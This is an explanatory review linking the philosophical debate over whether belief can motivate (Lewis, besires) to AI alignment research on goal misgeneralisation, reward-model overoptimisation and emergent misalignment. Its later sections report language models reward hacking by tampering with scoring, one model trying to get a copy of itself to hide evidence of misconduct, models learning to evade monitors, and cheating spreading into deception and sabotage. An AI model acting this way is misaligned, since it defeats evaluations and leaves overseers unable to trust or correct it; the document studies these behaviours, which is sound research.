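Other opponents of Hume propose a single state, called a "besire", that is both belief and desire. A besire about keeping a promise would represent keeping it as right and also move the person to keep it. *Towards a Procedural Deontology* describes the main difficulty as fitting such states into the way philosophers distinguish mental states by direction of fit. If someone sees that a promise is still unkept, a belief that it has been kept should go and a desire to keep it should stay, so one state apparently can't do both. The defender's best answer is that the besire has to fit the facts about whether keeping the promise is right, but moves the person to change a different fact, whether the promise is kept.

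In a 1995 paper, Ruth Millikan described "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which represent a fact and direct an action at once. A hen's food call, for example, indicates where the food is and also brings her chicks to it. Millikan regarded such representations as more primitive than separate beliefs and desires, which an animal must combine before it can act. In a frog whose detector for small, dark, moving things triggers a snap of the tongue, detecting and pursuing may not be separate at all. They become separate in more flexible systems, where one representation can serve many purposes.

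### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

A rational person might want things exactly as strongly as she believes them to be good. If so, an accurate account of her beliefs about goodness would also be an account of her desires. David Lewis named this thesis Desire as Belief, and in papers of 1988 and 1996 he argued that it is inconsistent with standard decision theory. In the simplest case, where a thing is either good or not, the thesis is

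V(A) = P(A would be good),

where V(A) is how much the person wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is her probability.

The argument relies on Invariance, which *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* describes as the assumption that how desirable something is doesn't depend on whether it is true. For example, learning that it will rain shouldn't change how much a gardener wants rain. Her probability that rain would be good must then also stay the same, so she must treat "it will rain" and "rain would be good" as independent. Lewis argues that she can't always do this, because other evidence can link them.

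Suppose that she starts with a probability of 1/4 for each of the four combinations. A reliable friend then tells her that it will rain tomorrow, or that rain would be good, or both. This rules out one combination, and she scales up the other three:

| | Rain would be good | Rain would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| It will rain | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| It won't rain | 1/3 | 0 |

Her probability that rain would be good is now 2/3, so by Desire as Belief she wants rain to degree 2/3. If she then learns that it will rain, only the top row remains, and the probability drops to 1/2. Desire as Belief requires her desire to fall to 1/2, while Invariance requires it to stay at 2/3.

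Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replies that desire should match expected goodness instead. The gardener would calculate the expected goodness of rain using only the cases in which it rains. That gives 1/2 both before and after she learns that rain is coming, so the conflict disappears. Broome adds that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this version, so it preserves a link between desire and the good but leaves open whether belief alone can motivate.

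Other replies give up a different premise. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggest that an anti-Humean could adopt a causal version of decision theory, or restrict Lewis's refutation to impossibly idealised agents. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) consider whether what counts as good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind. In any case, Lewis argues against an exact equation, so beliefs about what is good could still tend to produce desires even if no formula connects the two.

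### Something predicted, a means, and a standard

A robot may not have beliefs or desires in the full sense, but a concept can still play different roles in it. The robot can predict where the concept applies, bring about what the concept describes as a means to something else, or use the concept as its standard for ranking outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the last two roles in *Orthogonality*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, one person learns carpentry because she needs a table, and her neighbour learns it because he enjoys it.

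Take three tomato robots with the same perfect ripeness estimator. The Forecaster prints its estimates for the packing shed, but its arm takes whichever tomato is redder. The Earner takes the tomato that it predicts will earn more points under the current scoring rule, which it knows. The Picker takes the tomato with the higher ripeness estimate. Here is what each one takes:

| Choice of tomatoes | Points go to | Forecaster | Earner | Picker |
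|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe and red, or unripe and green | ripe fruit | ripe | ripe | ripe |
| Ripe but green, or unripe but painted red | ripe fruit | unripe | ripe | ripe |
| Ripe and red, or unripe and green | unripe fruit | ripe | unripe | ripe |

In the training greenhouse, only the situation in the first row occurs, and all three robots behave perfectly. A researcher who probed their networks for ripeness would also get the same excellent result for each. To tell the robots apart, the researcher would have to change either what occurs alongside ripeness or what ripeness leads to.

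Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar construction to argue for what they call the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent a mind is and what it ultimately wants can vary separately. They describe a mind that could work out how to make huge numbers of tiny titanium cubes if somebody paid it enough. A second mind could act directly on the same calculations and make cubes without payment. This second mind could also pass a written exam on ethics, since it could calculate which action was best without acting on the result. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the thesis is not a claim about how easy it is to create a mind with a particular goal by a particular method. Similarly, the tomato robots show that an accurate estimator is compatible with all three roles, but not which role a given training method would produce.

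Whether the Picker wants ripe tomatoes depends on the theory of desire. On a simple action-based theory it does, because it is disposed to take them. Timothy Schroeder holds instead that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On his theory, the Picker has no desires if its weights no longer change, however reliably it fetches ripe fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises a puzzle for theories that tie desire to judgements of goodness. Rats evidently want to get away from cats but don't seem to represent anything as good, so a system can pursue something without any concept of why it would be worth having.

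### Pursuit requires prediction, but not the reverse

A system can predict without pursuing anything, but pursuing goals flexibly seems to require prediction. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a version of this in 2025. They considered an agent that can carry out many different goals on request, including goals with many steps, and succeeds almost as often as the best possible agent. They assumed that the environment has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Under these conditions, an observer can estimate from the agent's choices alone how likely each action is to lead to each result. In that sense, the agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

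The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot picks tomatoes by twisting the stem, and we want to know how often a twist works. We ask it to make 100 twists and give it two ways to succeed. Either at most 50 stems come off cleanly, or more than 50 do. The robot must commit to one of these with its first move, and a nearly optimal robot will choose the likelier one. If we repeat the request with thresholds other than 50 and the robot switches at about 70, its choices imply that a twist works about 70% of the time. Longer sequences and a more competent robot give a more accurate estimate. But if an agent handles only goals it can reach in a single step, its choices needn't contain a model of how often its actions work.

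Knowing a concept doesn't imply pursuing it. The 70% figure is equally useful to a robot that tries to pick as many clean tomatoes as it can and to one that tries to ruin as many as it can. The agent in the theorem also gets its goals from the requests, so its model limits what it can achieve but doesn't determine what it aims at.

### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger, who has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in his essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" that a machine could understand what people meant by their instructions and still not do it. He was answering a common argument that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant, and so would do it. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes the central step of Bensinger's essay, which is that programmers have to write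 a system's first objective before the system is intelligent, and they don't fully understand human values themselves. Their mistakes continue to determine what the system does long after it has become clever enough to see what they should have written.

Barnett stresses that the genie in this story obeys the objective it has and is indifferent only to what the programmers had in mind. A MIRI research agenda from 2017, which Barnett also quotes, compares this with evolution. People know that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction, but few give up contraception for that reason.

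Nobody writes such an objective into a neural network. Training shapes both its concepts and whatever aims it has. The essay still shows that understanding an intention doesn't logically lead to adopting it, but it can't show how often training on human examples would produce a system that understands an intention and ignores it.

### Pointing at the right thing

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth describes how natural abstractions might lead to the right aims without special effort. He begins with an extreme case of knowledge without usable concepts, a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything they will ever do, so it contains their values somewhere, just as the people themselves do. But nobody could use those values as a target without first finding which pattern of molecules amounts to them. Wentworth sees pointing to the values as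 the hard part, and prediction alone doesn't accomplish it.

Neural networks are more promising than the simulation because they often represent complicated things, such as trees, with a single unit or direction. Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that networks trained to predict would also develop a simple representation of human values. A second round of training on data about what people want might then produce a system that acts on that representation.

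But such data are always a proxy. Suppose that human graders label tomatoes "ripe" or "unripe" from photographs. If their errors are random, a network can't do better than to use its existing ripeness variable. If they regularly mark scarred tomatoes as unripe, then with enough data the network will do better by predicting the graders' labels, including these errors. Wentworth therefore needs data good enough to lead the system to human values but too noisy for it to learn how people produced the labels, and he concedes that such data may not exist. Assuming a simple representation of values, he put the chance of success at 10 to 20%, and the chance for the whole path at about 10%, or half that in the long run. These are one person's estimates from 2020, before anyone had trained the language models that people later discussed in this debate.

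In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that even defining success is hard, because people's values mostly concern latent variables, which they infer rather than observe. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out whether that is true. Being fooled into thinking so would not satisfy her wish. A system that learned her values from her rankings of pictures of possible worlds could get them badly wrong. She would rank worlds with mass graves on the news low, and the system might infer that she prefers massacres that nobody reports.

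So the system should act on the real state of the world, not her estimate of it. But the things she cares about are variables in her own model of the world, and some of them may correspond to nothing outside it. If she values the happiness of ghosts, there is nothing in the world for the system to improve. If the system used her model, it would inherit her mistakes, but a better model might have no variable that matches hers. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables correspond to. Wentworth thinks the problem must have an answer in some cases. The pattern that "tree" picks out would help any mind make predictions, because examining one tree gives information about others. A theory of natural latents would help here if one could show that the variables people care about are natural latents.

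The Picker has the same problem on a small scale. Its standard is its own ripeness estimate, which happens to be perfect in the examples. If it could reach the lamp above the sorting table and make every tomato register as ripe, a standard based on the estimate would favour doing so, but one based on actual ripeness would not. Calling the concept the robot's standard doesn't settle which of these standards the robot has.

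### The dispute over language models

By 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, gave sensible answers to most everyday moral questions and usually did what people meant by a request. Barnett argued that this should make people at MIRI more optimistic about a task he calls value identification: building an explicit function that rates how good an outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. This takes more than understanding values, since a system that understands them might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gave its judgements openly, so a later version could serve as such a function. Barnett quoted MIRI researchers who had described the task as hard, and concluded that it had turned out easier than they had suggested. He didn't claim that they had expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, or that GPT-4 cared about maximising those values.

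Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to find it hard to predict human approval. He wrote that the complexity of human wishes matters because they have to get into the system's preferences, not just its predictive model. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the machine, if anyone could build it, but aren't what makes building it difficult. Soares, in a passage that Barnett cites, similarly wrote that most of the problem is pointing a powerful system at anything at all, not deciding what to point it at. Bensinger granted that good language understanding opens some new lines of research, but denied that it solves a major part of the problem.

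Part of this dispute is about who said what before 2023, which matters much less than what a function like GPT-4 is good for. One participant remarks that a program can also "phone a random person and ask what's good", and nobody thinks this solves the problem. Others answer that a language model is much more useful than a stranger on the phone because it is fast, can take in the whole context of a decision, and could be part of the system that makes the decision.

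This answer is reasonable, but a function that judges well in conversation may do worse as a target. Suppose it wrongly approves one bad plan in every 10,000. That would be an excellent record for answering questions. But a planner that searches a million plans for the one with the highest score will find about 100 of those mistakes, and may well choose one of them. Barnett mentions this kind of difficulty, calling it "edge instantiation", but we can learn little about it from GPT-4's ordinary conversations.

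A more important disagreement is over whether learning corrects preferences as it corrects beliefs. According to a reply from the pessimists' side, reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. A robot that believes frost ripens tomatoes will make bad predictions, and further learning will tend to remove the mistake. The Forecaster's aim of taking red tomatoes causes no bad predictions. The objection is that trainers choose what to penalise, so they can penalise the robot for taking unripe red tomatoes as readily as for a bad forecast.

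Penalties can correct a wrong aim only when it leads to a different choice from the right aim and the trainers can tell which choice was wrong. In the original greenhouse, trainers would never penalize the aim "red". Prediction errors are easier to catch because predictions can be checked against what actually happens, without anyone having to grade them.

Another participant argues that better understanding may not help even in principle, because it makes every goal easier to specify. Suppose, for illustration, that picking out "ripe" takes 40 bits in a crude model of the world and 12 in a better one, while picking out "red" takes 37 and 9. If training favours simple goals, and each extra bit halves a goal's chances, then "red" starts out 2³, or 8, times as likely as "ripe" in both models. The odds depend on the difference between the description lengths of the intended goal and its rivals,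 which a general improvement in understanding could leave unchanged. Nobody knows how to measure these lengths in a large network, or whether real training favours goals in this way.

### Concepts learned early

Language models learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing before further training shapes how they behave, so they already have concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty when that training begins. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that a system can know what honesty is without being moved by it. But he thinks that learning the concept so early makes it more likely to structure the system's motivation.

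Carlsmith contrasts this with natural selection, which Yudkowsky and Soares often use as an analogy. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people didn't come to want inclusive genetic fitness. He points out that they couldn't have, because nobody had that concept until quite recently. Natural selection had to act through other drives, such as hunger and lust. A training process that rewards honest answers can use a concept of honesty that the model already has.

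This weakens the analogy with evolution considerably. It doesn't establish that training will pick the right concept, because a language model also learns early on what flattery is and what sort of answer graders like. A model that aimed at pleasing the grader would often get the same reward as one that aimed at honesty. Carlsmith explains why the intended concept is a candidate. Judging how likely training is to pick it also requires comparing it with the other candidates, which is the question about the 12 bits and the 9.

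Carlsmith adds that fairly basic training has produced models that behave well in many situations unlike those they trained on. He complains that pessimists treat strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He says that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task. He also has doubts about his own case. Researchers who look inside networks are more likely to notice and report concepts they recognise, and he finds it quite plausible that the motivations of current systems would look alien if we really understood them.

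Carlsmith's optimism therefore rests partly on a different argument, that a system's motivations needn't be exactly right. A machine that reshaped the world according to its own long-term goals would need nearly perfect goals, but one that follows instructions and reliably refuses chances to act against people could have a somewhat odd concept of harm and still behave safely in the situations it actually meets. Similarly, image classifiers are useful even though they make some mistakes that no person would. Even so, he thinks relying on alien motives in machines more intelligent than people would be extremely dangerous.

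### Which premises experiments could test

The claim that a system can predict a concept accurately without pursuing it is conceptual, so one coherent example is enough to establish it. The Forecaster and the Picker are such an example, because they have the same estimator but different aims. No amount of success with language models could refute the claim, and Barnett and Carlsmith both accept it. The pointers problem is also at least partly conceptual, because we have to specify what in the world a person's values are about before we can test whether a system satisfies them.

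Yudkowsky describes shaping preferences as "theoretically hard" and accurate belief as "theoretically straightforward". The distinction between preference and belief is conceptual, but how hard it is to shape each one depends on what actual training methods do. It is an empirical question whether networks have a simple representation of human values, whether training adopts an early concept or a proxy for it, and whether penalties correct a wrong aim or only teach the system when to hide it. Settling the Humean dispute would not answer these questions, because even if no human belief motivates by itself, a training process could reliably connect a network's concept of ripeness to its arm.

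In the discussion of Barnett's post, one participant asks how anybody knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them, and what that would mean. The answer depends partly on what desire is. On an action-based theory, steady helpfulness is good evidence of a desire to help, but on Schroeder's theory it is evidence only if the system's own representations drive its learning. Another participant is willing to say that language models already care about people's preferences, and thinks the real question is whether powerful systems will do so robustly. He means that they care about nothing that conflicts with this concern, that it carries over correctly to new situations, and that it survives heavy optimisation. Without settling what desire is, an experimenter can test whether the concern carries over correctly by separating the intended concept from its proxies and recording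 what the system chooses.

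## Experiments on whether systems pursue the concepts they can recognise

To test whether a system pursues an intended concept or its proxy, experimenters train it where the two coincide, then observe it where they differ. If the system simply fails in the new setting, the result gives no evidence about its goal. For example, a tomato-picking robot that drops everything in a new greenhouse could have been pursuing either ripe fruit or red fruit. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, look for cases where the system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. They call this goal misgeneralisation.

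To distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from incompetence, one experiment tested whether an agent's path through a small grid was better explained by a goal of reaching some square or by a fixed rule with no goal. The calculated probability that the agent had a goal was 0.9999 for one that went skilfully to where its target had been during training, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and rules in advance, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

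### Scoring a supposed goal

The measure of MacDermott and colleagues, which gave the cheese-seeking mouse its score of 0.19, turns a named goal into predictions. For a single choice, these are:

probability of an option ∝ exp(β × expected value of the option).

The number β represents skill. At β = 0 the predicted choices are random, and as β grows they settle on the best option. The score is the average of

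log(predicted probability of the option chosen) + log(number of options),

using whichever β fits the choices best.

The average covers only circumstances that actually occur, which matters a lot when the cases that distinguish two goals are rare. Suppose a game offers two paths, and a coin lies at the end of the right-hand path in 98 levels out of 100. An agent that always goes right scores 0.69 for the goal "right" and 0.60 for the goal "coin". The scores are close, although the agent misses the coin in both levels where the goals differ. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish a true goal from one that correlates with it, and suggest studying how behaviour changes under interventions.

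The score also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. A system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be pointless. The measure doesn't separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later result only through an intermediate state, it must score at least as highly for goals about the intermediate state as for goals about the result. In a simulated walk beside a cliff, a perfect agent's score fell as they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

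*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition on conceptual and technical grounds, finds similar problems in attempts to locate goals inside a network, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be right about a single number for how goal-directed a system is. It is a weaker objection to most of the experiments, which compare two named goals in a test designed to tell them apart.

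### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs through a level, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks to play it from the screen image by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, while the rest of the level varied. In the test levels, it was in a random place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

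More varied training levels reduced the failure. A better reward would not have helped, because the reward was already what the trainers wanted. When the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels, the failure became much less common, and more variety reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. Mazes required more variation. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

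The goal that the CoinRun agents pursued instead is harder to identify. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. So the actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to predict high reward at the wall, and neither had learned the goal of getting the coin.

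CoinRun is an imperfect example of a system that recognises a concept without pursuing it, because nobody showed that the network had a variable for the coin that the actor didn't use. The network may have barely represented the coin, since training never required it to.

In another game, an agent came to treat a means as something like an end. It earned points by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

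### What prevents the failure

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem that explains why a few randomly placed coins help. Suppose that the best possible reward in any level is 1 and that the coin is away from the end in 0.5% of levels. An agent that ignores coins then earns an average reward at most 0.005 below the best possible. If training can stop once the average is within 0.01 of the best, it may produce this agent.

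One proposal is to train on regret, the difference between the agent's reward in a level and the reward the best agent would have got there. An adversary searches for levels where regret is high. If the agent ignores the coin and goes to its usual location, regret is high in levels where the coin is somewhere else, so the adversary supplies more of them. An agent that comes within 0.01 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the best possible reward for any mixture of the available levels. In simulated grid worlds, ordinary training on randomly chosen levels led to goal misgeneralisation, while current regret-based methods resisted it better, though not always.

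The guarantee assumes that levels that distinguish between the goals are available and that the reward in them is correct. The same two conditions limited what penalties could do in the dispute over language models. An agent described in *CoinRun* (2023) generalised correctly after continuing to learn in the test levels without any information about reward there, though it still needed access to those levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states, as a lemma, the general problem that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralisation.

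### Which goal an ambiguous history produces

More than one goal can fit a system's training, which leaves open which of them the system will adopt. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes containing coloured shapes. They trained 12 agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and 96 more to reach one object and then another. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes the agent had never seen.

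Training did not determine what an agent should do when it faced two objects at once, but the agents' choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and used the scores to predict which object in an unseen pair the agent would reach more often. The predictions were correct 89.73% of the time. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour. Agents also continued to value an object's features after a second stage of training in which those features earned no reward. If both training objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

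Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite preference in an agent they trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it usually chose the gem (89% of 102 cases), so colour mattered more than shape for this agent. A general rule about which features agents pursue is therefore unlikely to be as simple as "shape first". Brown and Young's more useful result is that an agent's whole training history affects what it pursues, in a way that a model with a few variables can predict. However, their agents are small image networks, and orderly choices don't show that an agent represents the scores internally.

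Language-model agents have shown a similar pull towards familiar objects. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a grid world always fetched the key it needed to open a door and reach its goal, but goal-like objects that served no purpose also influenced it. The suggested explanation is that keys usually mean progress in games and the task instructions didn't fully suppress this association. The agent's behaviour doesn't fit neatly into either "right goal" or "wrong goal", because it pursued the stated goal competently while also being drawn to something else.

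### Why an accurate recogniser can be a poor target

The CoinRun trainers could compute the right reward exactly, but nobody can do this for a concept such as "helpful answer". Developers therefore usually train one network to recognise good answers and reward a second network for producing answers that the first rates highly. The first network's rare mistakes then become a problem, as they did for the planner that searched a million plans.

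Suppose there are 1,000,000 options, of which 1,000 are good, and a detector that finds 99% of the good ones and wrongly accepts 0.1% of the rest:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Bad | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |

The detector is 99.9% accurate, with only 1,009 errors, but fewer than half of the 1,989 options it accepts are good. A system that searches for the highest-scoring option may do even worse than one that picks an accepted option at random. The table is also consistent with the very highest scores belonging to bad options, in which case the system would fail every time.

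Random error alone produces a milder version of this. Suppose an option's measured score is its true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread. An option that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points above average in quality, because selecting for high scores favours lucky errors as much as high quality. More selection still brings some improvement, but if true quality starts to fall as selection increases, the errors must follow some other pattern.

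### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested whether true quality falls when answers are optimised against a proxy for it. They needed a measure of true quality that they could apply thousands of times, so they used a large reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, and treated its score as the truth (the "gold" reward). This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

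They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gold reward followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gold reward would peak at 1.25 when n is about 1,400, and it would have dropped to 1.16 by n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000, so the fit isn't just hindsight.

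Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Making the language model larger had little effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from methods that train no separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts are used in place of the gold reward. A quadratic curve in d fitted those results about equally well, so the formula's exact form may not be meaningful.

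More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward under idealised assumptions. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of the true reward and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once comparisons are the bottleneck, the gain therefore grows roughly as √log M, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies √log M by only about 1.4. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The peak gold reward fitted √log M well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. But plain log M reached 0.990, so these data say more about how slow the growth is than about its exact form.

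Optimising a proxy can raise the true reward before lowering it, or lower it from the start, depending on which outputs the proxy misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a model with a few possible outputs. When the proxy overrated rare, poor outputs, optimisation first raised the true reward from 0.3085 to about 0.67, and stronger optimisation then lowered it to about 0.40. When the proxy overrated an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the start.

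### Two equally accurate reward models

The location of errors also explains a striking result in Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained two reward models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, on preference pairs from the same collection. Both agreed with the gold reward on 79.8% of pairs that they hadn't trained on. Wang and colleagues then used each one to train small language models, and asked the results ordinary factual questions as well as questions about laws, novels, towns and other things that don't exist:

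| Language model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before this training | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before this training | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, rewarded by the Qwen proxy | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, rewarded by the Qwen proxy | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, rewarded by the Llama proxy | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, rewarded by the Llama proxy | 98% | 30% |

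Neither proxy checked facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and the Llama proxy gave them to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. A measure of accuracy did not reveal this difference. The language models didn't exploit every weakness in the proxies. Neither proxy penalised answers that agreed with a user's mistake, but these answers earned no extra reward and did not become more common in training.

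In these experiments the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, although 41 to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a penalty for moving far from the original model. Their models have only one or two billion parameters. Like Gao's and Aouad's teams, they used reward models to define the truth, with other language models as a check. All of these studies show what a system does when the target is a flawed recogniser, but not whether the system itself represented what people wanted more accurately than the recogniser did.

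### Cheating that a model can recognise

More capable language models can be asked whether they recognise a concept. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives models programming and research tasks and scores the results automatically. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how some models got high scores by interfering with the scoring or finding the expected answer instead of doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and in every run on one research task. Reward hacking was far more common where the model could read the whole scoring program.

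In one case, METR asked o3 ten times afterwards whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, adding instructions to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat made almost no difference, and o3 still cheated in most runs. When the instructions presented the work as helping scientists with real-world research, it cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. People who do METR's tasks can earn money for a high score, but METR knows of only one who did anything similar.

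o3 is a much closer example than CoinRun of a system that recognises a concept but doesn't pursue it, because o3 could classify its own conduct correctly. On some tasks, though, it reliably judged that its shortcut was what the user wanted. The scientific scenario was also contrived enough that the model might have recognised it as a test, and a model may treat a test as a game in which loopholes are fair. Finally, o3's answers afterwards don't prove that the same judgement played any part while it was doing the task, although METR found reasoning about the cheating in the working text that o3 produced before its answers.

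METR points out that o3 receives no reward in these tests, so the behaviour must come from its training. The model may have learned to aim for a high score, or it may have learned a habit of trying whatever tended to score well before. Some of METR's runs look more like habit. On a set of coding-contest problems, o3 often wrote code to find the answers, as if they were stored somewhere it could read them, when there were none.

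A year later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same test software. The cheating made it almost impossible to measure the model's ability. METR estimates a time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
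|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider these figures robust, and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post because it drew on confidential material, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. Concealment suggests some grasp of what people would object to, but we would also expect it from a system that had separately learned that visible misconduct gets corrected.

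A developer could use a monitor to detect cheating and penalise the model for it. METR's 2025 post warns that this rewards cheating the monitor can't detect, and cites some evidence of models learning to evade a monitor. If a later model cheated less in tests, one would need to know how its developer achieved this before treating the change as evidence of a different goal.

### Training that makes use of an existing concept

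Other experiments support Carlsmith's suggestion that training can attach behaviour to a concept a language model already has. The clearest evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming about a fifth of the time. They called this emergent misalignment.

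The control experiment is more informative than the percentage because it shows that the code alone wasn't responsible. Training on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A natural explanation is that the model already had a concept of an assistant that harms the people it works for, and that adopting this character was an easy way to fit the examples.

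Researchers at OpenAI found support for this inside the network by using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model before and after such training. One feature they found was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model along the feature's direction produced misaligned answers, and steering a misaligned model the opposite way produced fewer of them. Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found similar "persona vectors" for traits such as flattery. A model's shift along one of these directions during further training predicted how strongly it would show the trait afterwards. However, steering can't show that such a direction represents a goal, because steering along a direction that represents a style of talking could change the answers in the same way.

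Developers also use such concepts deliberately. In character training, a model produces answers and judges them against a written description of the character it should have. Sharan Maiya and colleagues (2025) trained three open models on 11 characters, including a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. The trained characters withstood prompts designed to break them better than characters produced by instructions or steering. This is evidence against the view that training teaches a language model only what people approve of and leaves its conduct elsewhere unchanged. However, the tests mostly measured how the models talk. In METR's tasks, a model can gain by departing from its usual character, and few tests of character offer a comparable incentive.

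Both kinds of result can hold for the same model. METR suggests that its tasks are more like the settings where developers train models to get high scores than those where they train them to follow people's intentions. The two stages of training can also affect each other, as they did in Brown and Young's mazes. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage work in other settings. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared.

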